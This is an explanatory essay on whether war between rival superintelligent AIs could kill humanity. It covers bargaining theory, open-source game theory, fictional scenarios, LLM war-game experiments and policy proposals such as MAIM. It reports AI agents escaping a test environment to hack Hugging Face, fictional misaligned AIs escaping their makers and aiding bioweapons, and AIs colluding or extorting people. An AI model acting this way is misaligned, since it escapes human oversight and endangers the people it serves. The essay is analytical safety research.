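# Would war between rival superintelligent AI systems kill humanity as collateral damage?

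## What is the worry, and why do others expect rival AIs to protect people?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. None exists yet, and most writing about the danger concerns a single one that escapes human control. Some writers ask what would happen if several existed at once and had different goals. Such AIs might go to war and kill people as collateral damage, the way villagers die when two armies fight in their fields. Other writers think people would be safer with several AIs, because no single one could do as it liked.

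Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, warned in TomDispatch's *AI Versus AI* in 2023 that superintelligent machines "could end up fighting one another, obliterating all human life in the process". The essay, which also ran as The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War*, starts from real military software. The Pentagon had asked for $1.4 billion in its 2024 budget for a network that would gather data from sensors across all US forces, pick out targets and recommend weapons. Klare expected the network to be linked to nuclear command eventually, and thought Russia and China were building similar systems. In a clash near Taiwan, for example, one side's software might misread the data and order a strike, the other side's software might retaliate, and the exchange could turn nuclear before any officer could stop it. Klare called this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010,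 when trading algorithms helped knock 10% off the stock market before people could restore order.

This mechanism does not require a superintelligence. Klare's "robot generals" blunder while acting for the states that own them. Klare's more recent article, *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), instead argues that a superintelligent AI would owe its makers no loyalty and would pursue its own interests. Its evidence is an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the AI agents attacked a company, the incident is evidence about whether AIs stay within bounds, but hardly about whether they would fight each other. The full worry combines the independent goals in the 2026 article with the rivalry in the 2023 essay, so that AIs go to war for their own reasons and people are caught between them.

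### One ruler or several

An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want, and misaligned if it pursues something else. *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that shaped much of this debate, argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an AI's intelligence does not determine whether it is aligned.

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several AIs or AI-backed powers exist and none controls the rest. Its opposite is a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify. A singleton could also form without conquest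 if enough agents adopted a self-enforcing code, under which they treated those who followed it better than those who broke it. By that definition, rival AIs that bound themselves to a lasting treaty would have formed a singleton.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that the world ends up with a singleton, but is of two minds about whether people should want one. A singleton can end arms races, which come first on Bostrom's list of problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. But while other states can overtake a state that goes bad, invade it or take in its refugees, a bad singleton leaves nobody outside to do this. Bostrom also warns that trying to set up a singleton by force, against opponents with real power, is dangerous in itself. Such an attempt is one obvious way for a war between AIs to start.

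In the multipolar chapter of his book, Bostrom describes how a world of many AIs can go badly for people even without war. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary, he assumes cheap machine substitutes for workers, light regulation and secure property rights. Wages then fall to roughly what the machines cost to run, possibly below what a person needs to live. All income goes to the owners of capital, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. If newly created minds can also draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the pool runs short, which happens fast because software copies itself much faster than people have children. SuperSummary's account of the book adds that, over longer periods, evolutionary pressure could wear away the values that make life worth living.

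### Four claims

The fear of dying in the AIs' war is much more specific than a general fear of AI. It comes true only if all of these hold:

1. Several superintelligences of comparable strength exist at the same time.
2. They fight, instead of striking a deal.
3. The fighting, if nobody shields people from it, kills everyone and not merely a great many.
4. Nobody able to shield people does so, whether that is an aligned AI, a government or one of the warring AIs.

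Each claim matters only if the ones above it are true, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the four claims an even chance, given the ones before it, would give all four together a one in sixteen chance. People could still be in danger even if that probability is low. If the first claim fails because one AI has beaten the rest, that AI may be misaligned, and if the second fails because the AIs made peace, their peace may not include people.

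The worry also covers only collateral deaths, in which no AI aims to kill people but the war destroys what they need, such as food, power or breathable air. Deliberate killing can happen in the same war. An AI might attack people because they run its enemy's power stations, or because they could build another rival. Klare's nuclear exchange involves both kinds of death, since the missiles are aimed at one country's people and the rest of humanity dies of the consequences. The difference matters for the fourth claim because an AI with no reason to harm people might spare them if doing so took little effort, while one that counts them as enemy assets has a reason not to.

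### The case for many AIs

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has argued for years that if somebody builds a badly behaved AI, better-behaved and more capable AIs will take it down, as the police take down criminals. Many advocates of open-source AI agree. They want companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that the means of defence are not limited to a handful of firms.

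There are good reasons to expect rival AIs to protect people. Societies already cope with a fair number of dangerous people because those people face many others with more resources. Mistakes are also easier to recover from in a world with many AIs. If the first superintelligence is misaligned but cannot seize everything, its makers' competitors can learn from the failure and build a better one, whereas a misaligned AI that controlled everything would leave no chance to try again. Rivals could also protect people without fighting, because an AI that knows others would resist it has a reason not to try to seize power.

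LeCun's statements in 2026 rest on other grounds. In the June keynote to the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun argued on cultural and democratic grounds that people need a wide choice of AI assistants for the same reason that they need a varied press. Asked about the Hugging Face attack in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the test environments were leaky. In October, according to the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), LeCun said that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and dominate humanity. In the most recent statement, a November post reported in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's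 Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026), LeCun accused the head of the AI company Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed.

Of these, the point about gradual progress supports the policing argument most strongly. Good AIs can restrain a bad one only if it is not far more capable than they are, and slow, widely shared progress would keep the gap small. Publishing weights also helps keep it small, but it equips attackers as well as defenders. Faisal also reports Amodei's complaint that once the weights are out, nobody can monitor their use or take them back.

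The police analogy has a further weakness. Police usually arrive after the crime, which is tolerable for a burglary but too late for an engineered plague. And if good AIs have to take down a bad one that resists, they are fighting a war between AIs. The second of the four claims has then come true, and people are relying on the good side to win quickly and without doing great damage. Rivalry protects people much more reliably when it deters an attack than after deterrence has failed.

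### A ten per cent bet

In a draft posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that humanity ends up with a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this gives people better prospects. They add that even if most of the AIs are misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

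The arithmetic is right as far as it goes. With ten AIs whose alignment is independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty it is 88%. But whether a tenth is *enough* depends on how large a share of aligned AIs it takes to keep people alive, and on this the result turns completely:

| Number of AIs | Chance that at least 5% are aligned | Chance that at least 30% are aligned |
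|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 100 | 98% | practically zero |

Having many AIs makes the outcome predictable, which helps only if the typical outcome is survivable. If a few aligned AIs can protect everyone, adding more AIs increases safety. But if nearly a third of the AIs must be aligned, a large population makes failure almost certain, and the single bet with a 10% chance of success was better. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, but the thought experiment does not specify how large that must be.

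Independence is also doubtful. Companies train similar systems on similar data with similar methods, and a method that fails in one laboratory may well fail in all of them. If all the AIs succeed or fail together, a thousand of them give the same 10% chance as one. If there is an even chance that they do, the 88% for twenty AIs drops to 49%. LeCun's own plan for diversity has this problem. Project Tapestry, the effort promoted in the UN keynote, would train one global model from which each country makes its own version, and a deep flaw in the shared model could pass to every version.

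Then there is strength. A tenth of the AIs need not hold a tenth of the power, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own model gives reasons to doubt that several comparable AIs would survive at all. In its simplest version there are two. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second, which started later, prepares a defence as soon as it can. If the attack takes time *AT*, the defence takes *DT* and the second AI lags by *LT*, the first AI wins whenever

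*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

The defender has to make up its late start as well as build its defence, so the leader has the advantage even if attack and defence take equally long. The time each AI takes to become capable does not affect the result, because the model gives both the same delay. In the authors' example for someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days, a single AI prevails with a probability of at least 92%. The inputs are illustrative, and the model leaves out bargaining, repeated rounds and attacks that partly succeed. Still, it means that the authors' preferred outcome, a world with several AIs, may need deliberate effort to bring about, and their recommendations all aim to make it more likely.

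Finally, an aligned AI must be able to defend people, which is harder than defending itself. It can keep copies of itself in many places, but people need food and air where they live. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make people easier to defend by developing defensive technology first. The coalition argument faces a similar difficulty, because small states have votes, bases or minerals to offer, but it is not obvious what people would offer a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, replies that the AIs would reach a balance among themselves that excludes people.

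Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs to one, but concede that in a long war humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty". The probability of war needed to reverse that preference depends on how likely each AI is to be aligned. Assume, generously to their view, that there are ten independent AIs and that a single aligned one is enough to save everyone, unless a war kills them first. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten AIs are still safer than one unless the probability of such a war is about 85% or more. If each has a 60% chance, a lone AI already gives humanity a 60% chance of survival, so a 40% risk of fatal war is enough to cancel the advantage of having ten. The case for rival AIs is therefore strongest for people who are pessimistic about alignment, and it weakens as alignment improves.

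### Services instead of rivals

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, rejects a premise that both sides share. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that superintelligence need not arrive as agents with lasting goals. AI research already produces systems for particular tasks, and as those systems take over more of the research, they speed up the production of new ones. Drexler calls the end result Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of services that can together do any task, including designing new services. Each service has a limited job, budget and time. A service that designs bridges has no long-term plans and nothing to defend, so it has no reason to fight a service that translates contracts. On this view, the first of the four claims fails because superhuman ability can be abundant without creating rivals.

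The main objection is that people want agents. A system that can complete a long project on its own is worth more to its owner than a set of tools that someone must direct, so whoever insists on tools will lose business. The market seems to be moving that way. In the UN keynote, LeCun described a future in which everyone manages a staff of digital helpers, and the systems that attacked Hugging Face were agents working on a task with several steps. According to SuperSummary, Bostrom's book raises a second difficulty, which is that a tool that searches hard enough for solutions can find dangerous ones or begin to behave like an agent without anyone planning it. Drexler accepted that people could build agents and argued only that they don't have to. Even if they never did, governments could buy AI services and use them against one another. The war would then look much like the one Klare described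 in 2023, with states as the rivals and far better weapons.

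## Would rival superintelligences fight or make a deal?

War destroys things that either side could have used. If two AIs can both foresee roughly how a war would end, they can agree to that outcome beforehand and avoid the losses. States could do the same, yet they still go to war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) presents a model of why, which researchers who study conflict between AIs have adopted.

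### A split that beats fighting

Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute resources worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as shares of the prize, the bargaining range gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range's width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

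Suppose that A is improving quickly and that by next year its chance of winning will be 0.95. War will then be worth 85 to A, so A will accept no less than 85, which leaves B at most 15. Fighting today is worth 30 to B, so B attacks now unless A can bind itself not to use its future strength. Such an attack is called a preventive war. It results from a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because nothing would hold one of them to it later.

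A would willingly promise B 40 permanently, since that leaves A with 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from war. But A could break the promise next year, and B knows it. Handing over the 40 in advance solves this if B can take it all today and use it up. It may not work if the resources arrive slowly, like sunlight or the output of a mine. Suppose they arrive in ten yearly instalments of 10. Even if A hands over the whole first instalment, B can get at most 14.5 of the remaining 90 once next year comes. B's total would then be at most 24.5, less than the 30 it can expect from war, so B attacks.

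Nobody in this example has misjudged anything. As Fearon points out, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack.

A large first-strike advantage has a similar effect. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first but 0.45 when B attacks first, A wants at least 65 to hold back and B wants at least 45. That adds up to 110, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone had caused many wars between states, but thought they made other disputes harder to settle. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Computer chips are a good example, because an AI that gives them up in exchange for peace is weaker in the next negotiation.

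The commitment problem looks worse for AIs than for states, whose relative strength usually shifts over years or decades. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between AIs and people and expects sudden jumps in AI capability to undermine any bargain. Such jumps would undermine a bargain between two AIs just as easily. Goldstein also notes that the model stops being useful when one side is vastly stronger, because that side then loses almost nothing by fighting and has little reason to negotiate.

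### Secrets, spite and clashing promises

A deal can fail for reasons other than shifting power. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why highly capable AIs might end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better.) The work comes from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk.

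One answer is private information. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 60%, but B has a secret weapon and puts its own chance at 65%. A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 55, so they fight. B could resolve the disagreement by revealing the weapon, but A would then prepare for it. Fearon describes Japan as being in this position before its 1904 war with Russia. The Russians underrated the Japanese army, and Japan could not have convincingly corrected them without revealing how it planned to win.

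Unlike generals, AIs may be able to prove their strength without revealing their secrets. Clifton and colleagues suggest that each AI could copy itself, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report back only what the bargain requires. A could then learn the odds of winning without learning how B's weapon works.

Promises made too early can also cause a war. Suppose that, before talking, A binds itself to accept no less than 65 and B binds itself to accept no less than 45. Either demand would have been reasonable alone, since both fall within the bargaining range, but together they add up to 110. Being better at keeping promises does not help here and may do harm, because an AI that can bind itself irrevocably has a reason to do so before its rival does. Clifton and colleagues propose that each side commit in advance to a second round of bargaining if the first commitments clash.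 This should help if both sides adopt it before making their demands.

Finally, an AI may not mind fighting. A spiteful AI values its rival's losses, which offset its own, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than settle for less than it wanted. Clifton and colleagues think an AI is unlikely to have these preferences in pure form. Milder versions are easier to imagine, since training that rewards an AI for outscoring its opponents also rewards it for hurting them. Any spite narrows the bargaining range, which worsens the other problems.

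*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that AIs aligned with different people can still fight if those people's interests diverge. It also distinguishes conflict, in which AIs with different goals fail to cooperate, from collusion, in which AIs cooperate where people need them to compete. If two misaligned AIs made a treaty to divide the Earth between them, they would avoid conflict by colluding.

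### Promises that a rival can check

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a promise that nobody can enforce. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Rational players defect if they play only once and cannot see each other's plans.

Computer programs can sometimes do better because they can read each other's code before they act. The study of such games is called open-source game theory. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both designers submit this program, both programs cooperate. If one designer submits anything else, the other's program defects, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The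 test is brittle because a cooperative program fails it if its code differs by even one space.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for proofs instead. One of them defects unless it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. When the researchers asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do, around 95% guessed that both would defect.

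The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". Any short enough proof of it would lead both programs to cooperate, so the condition holds. A proof therefore exists, and both programs find it. The programs can also cooperate without certainty. If each program needs only a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and then cooperates with probability *q* itself, both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or 90% when *q* is 0.95.

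The same theorem can also lead to war. Consider a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect, because a short proof that both defect would make both defect. A small difference in design can therefore decide between peace and war, and most experts misjudge its effect. In 2022, Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when the wary program meets the trusting one. The time their basic proof search takes also grows exponentially with the length of the proof, although they expect better search methods to be much faster.

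A bigger obstacle is that the wary program refuses to cooperate with an opponent whose code is too complex to analyse. Today's AIs are like this, since their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Each AI would also need to know that the code it is shown is the code that controls the other's weapons. Hammond and colleagues describe many of the results on mutual transparency as still very much theoretical.

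Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligences to make a deal anyway. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. If that proved too hard, two AIs could jointly oversee building a third that both trust. In the example above, A and B would hand power to an AI designed to give A 60 and B 40 permanently, so A's faster growth would no longer matter. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell whether the AI's design was a swindle.

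Clifton and colleagues see the same possibilities but give reasons why they might come too late. Early AIs may be able to start a devastating war before they can examine a rival's mind or design a trustworthy successor. Even AIs that know how to make themselves transparent may not risk spending months on it while a rival gets stronger. And some minds may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations that take a lot of computing power. The first two obstacles suggest that war is most likely soon after several powerful AIs appear, and less likely among mature superintelligences that have survived that period.

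### Mortal enemies or natural allies

Some writers think misaligned AIs would inevitably fight each other. If one wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with pencils, each threatens the other as much as it threatens people. Every new AI joins the fight, even an updated version of an old one, because the update may have changed its goals. The arrival of new rivals also gives each AI a reason to attack soon. Suppose an AI has probability *P* of defeating humanity and must then beat all the other AIs. If there are *N* equally strong AIs in total, its chance of final victory is *P*/*N*. If *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year, waiting improves that chance only while *N* grows more slowly than *P*. If *N* grows faster, the AI has its best chance if it attacks immediately, even though the attack has a 99% chance of failing. On this view, people should expect a series of reckless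 attacks by weak AIs.

The point about haste is a good one, and it is another example of the commitment problem. But opposed goals do not by themselves make war inevitable, because the AIs could divide the universe, with one making paperclips in its share and the other making pencils. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips should prefer a guaranteed 60% of the universe to a 60% chance of winning all of it after a war has damaged it. To show that war is inevitable, one would also have to show that no such split would last.

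Others expect AIs to ally against people even if they are hostile to each other. Rival colonial powers often settled their differences at the expense of the people they colonised. Their diplomats met constantly, while the colonised had few chances to make a counter-offer. AIs could likewise exchange proposals with each other far faster than with people, so each would find it easier to make a deal with its worst rival than with humanity.

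This explains well who would be left out of a deal, but it gives much less reason to expect a deal. Britain and France had plenty of diplomats and still fought over North America and India in the Seven Years' War. Communicating quickly helps two sides find a split they both like, but the side that is growing stronger can still demand a new one.

### A negotiation in fiction

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes three AIs that face this problem. Elara-3 is an aligned American AI, and Deep-2 is a misaligned Chinese one. Agent-4 is a misaligned American AI that has escaped from its makers and persuaded over a dozen governments to run it.

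Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of drones and missiles and help terrorists make viruses. Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and waiting would lower it, because Elara-3 has far more computing power. So they are in B's position and try to push the world into war. Iran attacks an American company's data centre with drones, but the United States retaliates with restraint. With their best opportunity gone, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal.

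They agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 25%. Elara-3 will keep the Earth and get the other 25% of space, which it will look after for America and its allies. Deep-2 and Agent-4 are the weaker side, so their three-quarters share seems odd. In Fearon's model, a side with a 10% chance of winning can get 75% only if war would cost its opponent at least 65% of the prize. Elara-3 rates the cost of war very high because it cares about the people who would die and would rather keep a small share than risk losing everything. Being aligned may therefore weaken an AI's bargaining position.

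Making the deal last is the hard part. At first, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips, so nobody can train a stronger AI. This preserves the balance of power while factories spend nearly a year making chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that all three have designed to enforce both a public arms treaty and their secret division of space. The scenario ends peacefully, with Agent-4 and Deep-2 leaving for the stars.

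The author notes that the deal might just as plausibly have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have tried to take over and world war would have followed. The author could not say which outcome was more likely and chose peace largely because it was easier to model, so the peaceful ending is not evidence that peace is more probable than war. The scenario is useful for showing how much the peace requires: inspectors in data centres, mass surveillance, new hardware and governments that agree to all of it within weeks.

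*AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, has two endings, and both include a bargain between an American and a Chinese AI. In one, the United States slows down and builds an aligned AI, which lets the misaligned Chinese AI have part of space, and people survive. In the other, the race continues, and the two AIs, both misaligned, also build a joint successor, which later kills everyone. The deal holds in both endings, and people's survival depends on whether one of the AIs is aligned. The 2026 author tried endings without Consensus-1, or with a different treaty, and ran into problems, but also admits taking the idea from *AI 2027*. The three stories are therefore not independent evidence that AIs would settle on a joint enforcer.

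### War games with today's models

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how existing AIs play simple games of war. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini played 320 games in total, with copies of the same model playing each other. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes for each player as in a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking alone was best, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. Each game lasted at most ten rounds, but the players normally did not know this. Chupilkin changed one feature of the game at a time and ran 80 games of each version.

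| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 52% |
| Three players | 81% | 78% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 65% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% | 21% |

Adding a third player made war more common for all four models, by 5 to 30 percentage points, and this result matters most for the question of rival AIs. War increased even more when the models knew which round would be the last. They reasoned that there was no point in keeping the peace in that round, so there was none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Letting the models exchange messages reduced war, even though the messages weren't binding. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that any player planning to attack should announce it one round ahead.

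The choice of model mattered as much as the rules. Across all versions of the game, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before the players had any experience of each other, so these wars seem to reflect the models' existing tendencies more than a response to a rival's behaviour.

Older experiments also found a lot of aggression. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which five language models were tested running eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in some form, even when they started from a neutral scenario and had peaceful options. But AIs can also cooperate without being asked. In Chupilkin's basic game, Sonnet kept the peace all 20 times, even though the players could not see each other's messages.

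These results are weak evidence about how superintelligences would behave. The models in Chupilkin's games had no goals of their own at stake, and they took their preferences from a few lines of instructions. They also could not divide a prize, grow stronger, inspect each other's code or build an enforcer. In the theory, these abilities determine whether rivals go to war, so the games don't show whether AIs that had them would use them in time.

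## If they fought, would the war kill everyone?

Andrew Critch, who led the work on programs that cooperate by finding proofs, tells two short stories about automated war in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In both, two countries each build an AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In the first story, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and its allies as soon as it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second, people watch the system's reports and have public orders to retaliate in the same way. The system gives them false information, they follow their orders, and the war kills everyone.

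Like Klare, Critch calls this a flash war. Better detection would make the malfunction rarer, but Critch focuses on what the two versions share, which is that each side deters a major threat with a major threat. While both sides are ready to annihilate each other and have no way to de-escalate, any serious error could start the war. If the chance of a fatal false alarm is 1% each year, the chance of at least one over fifty years is 39%. Halving the annual chance would still leave a 22% chance over the same period.

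The version with people in it assumes that they will obey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of American missiles and correctly judged it false. Human oversight helps if the overseers have the time and freedom to doubt the machine, but a public order to retaliate is meant to take that freedom away.

Critch also describes a slow war, in which both sides of a world war reluctantly build more and more autonomous weapons to target enemy citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. Critch thinks a flash war may be more likely to end in extinction, because a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to step in. But all of these stories state without argument that everyone dies, so they are more useful for understanding how a war could start than how deadly it would be.

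### An American lead or mutual sabotage

States could start such a war by themselves. RAND, an American policy research organisation, concluded in 2025 that AI probably won't directly trigger a major war, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression and people still oversee the machines. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) is less reassuring. It points out that Cold War proxy conflicts stayed limited partly because leaders had hours to decide and could deny what their clients were doing. AI could take away that time and deniability. The paper judges only the direction of this effect, not its size, but the effect would weaken the restraints that RAND relies on.

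The race to build superintelligence gives states another reason to fight. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to keep a "healthy lead", which would give them a margin of error in a dangerous period and let them stop the technology from spreading.

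But a rival can follow the same reasoning. If an American lead means China will soon be at America's mercy, China has a reason to attack first, which is the commitment problem again. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* adds that the danger exists even if no AI could take over the world, as long as someone believes one is about to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among several reasons why racing would be bad even for the likely winner. As supporters of racing see it, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But these numbers leave out the added risks of war, misuse and losing control of the AI. If those risks lower a country's payoff by 1.5 whenever it races, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual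 restraint. A country that is certain its rival will race still does better by racing too (0.5 instead of 0), so avoiding a race depends a lot on whether each country can influence what the other expects.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes replacing the race for AI dominance with a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that bids for dominance must expect rivals to sabotage its project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike the data centres. The paper argues that states are already in roughly this position because large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take three to five times as long as building it above ground. To keep sabotage from growing into a wider war, the paper recommends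 that states announce in advance how they would escalate, allow inspections and build data centres far from cities.

MAIM tries to deter threats with threats, so Critch's criticism applies to it. Everyone can recognise a missile launch, but an AI project becomes threatening gradually and partly in secret. A state could easily strike a harmless project or wait too long to strike a dangerous one, and the final stage of escalation is ordinary war. The plan also works only while there is a project to sabotage. Once a superintelligence has copied itself to many places, destroying a data centre may not stop it. MAIM might therefore prevent rival superintelligences from emerging, but it would be much less useful once they exist.

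In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make preventive war less tempting by convincing its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. A public promise would put its reputation at stake, but it might gain far more than it lost by breaking the promise. Leaders are also replaced, and overwhelming power may change those who hold it. The more reliable options would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival this way, though some of these depend on technology that does not exist.

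Patell and Guest admit that it may be impossible to fully reassure a rival that is sure the United States will get, and wants to use, a decisive advantage. Partial reassurance could still be enough for a rival with doubts. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that it would use it to destroy them. Together, these give a 12.5% chance of destruction. Persuading them that the United States would have only a 20% chance of using the advantage this way lowers the total to 5%, which may be too low to justify risking a nuclear war.

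### How a war would reach bystanders

Some weapons harm people beyond their targets. Smoke from burning cities dims the sun over neutral countries, and an engineered disease keeps spreading after it reaches its target. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* warns that advanced AI could also lead to new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones.

The AIs could also wreck the systems that keep people alive. Data centres need electricity, so each AI would have a reason to attack the other's power supply. Water pumps, hospitals and cold stores run on the same grid, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, critical transformers can take years to replace. An AI with its own generators could keep fighting through a blackout that left cities without food.

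Wartime industry may be the most dangerous of these, because war changes how much an AI gives up by sparing people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. With a loss that small, an AI that cared about people only slightly might spare them.

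An AI at war would risk defeat if it thought about the distant future in this way. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations divide the Earth between them and fortify their shares in case of a future war. Each of their factories builds five more every day, so an organisation that paused for one day to protect farmland would have a sixth as many factories as a rival that started with the same number. Greenblatt makes an exception for this situation. He says slight concern for people may not save them if AIs are in an industrial race, cannot coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share of their resources by protecting people.

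Other deaths would be deliberate. An AI might attack its rival's workers or, as *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests, kill people to stop them from creating more AIs. Greenblatt also expects that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one would benefit from mass deaths. If each of fifty AIs had an independent 2% chance of benefiting, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would.

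### Deaths that deter nobody

The prospect of terrible losses usually makes war less attractive, but an AI is deterred only by losses it cares about. In the earlier bargaining example, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, which left a bargaining range from 50 to 70. Now suppose the war would also kill every human. If neither AI values people at all, those numbers stay the same, and human extinction gives the AIs no additional reason to make peace.

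Suppose instead that B values people and counts their deaths as a further loss of 30. War is then worth nothing to B, so B will accept any share to avoid it. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 50 to 100. Peace is easier to reach, but A can demand nearly everything. The aligned AI in the AI Futures Project's scenario gave up most of space for much the same reason.

A could go further and threaten people who would otherwise have been in no danger, just to force concessions from B. This extortion works only if B cares about those people. B might adopt a policy of never giving in, since A gains nothing from a threat it knows will fail. But if A doubts the policy and tests it, people die. Extortion does at least give A a reason to keep its hostages alive, which an AI indifferent to people doesn't have.

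### Most people or everyone?

A war that killed most people would be the worst disaster in history, but not extinction. Nuclear war is the best-studied example. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites 2022 estimates that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people and one between the United States and Russia over 5 billion.

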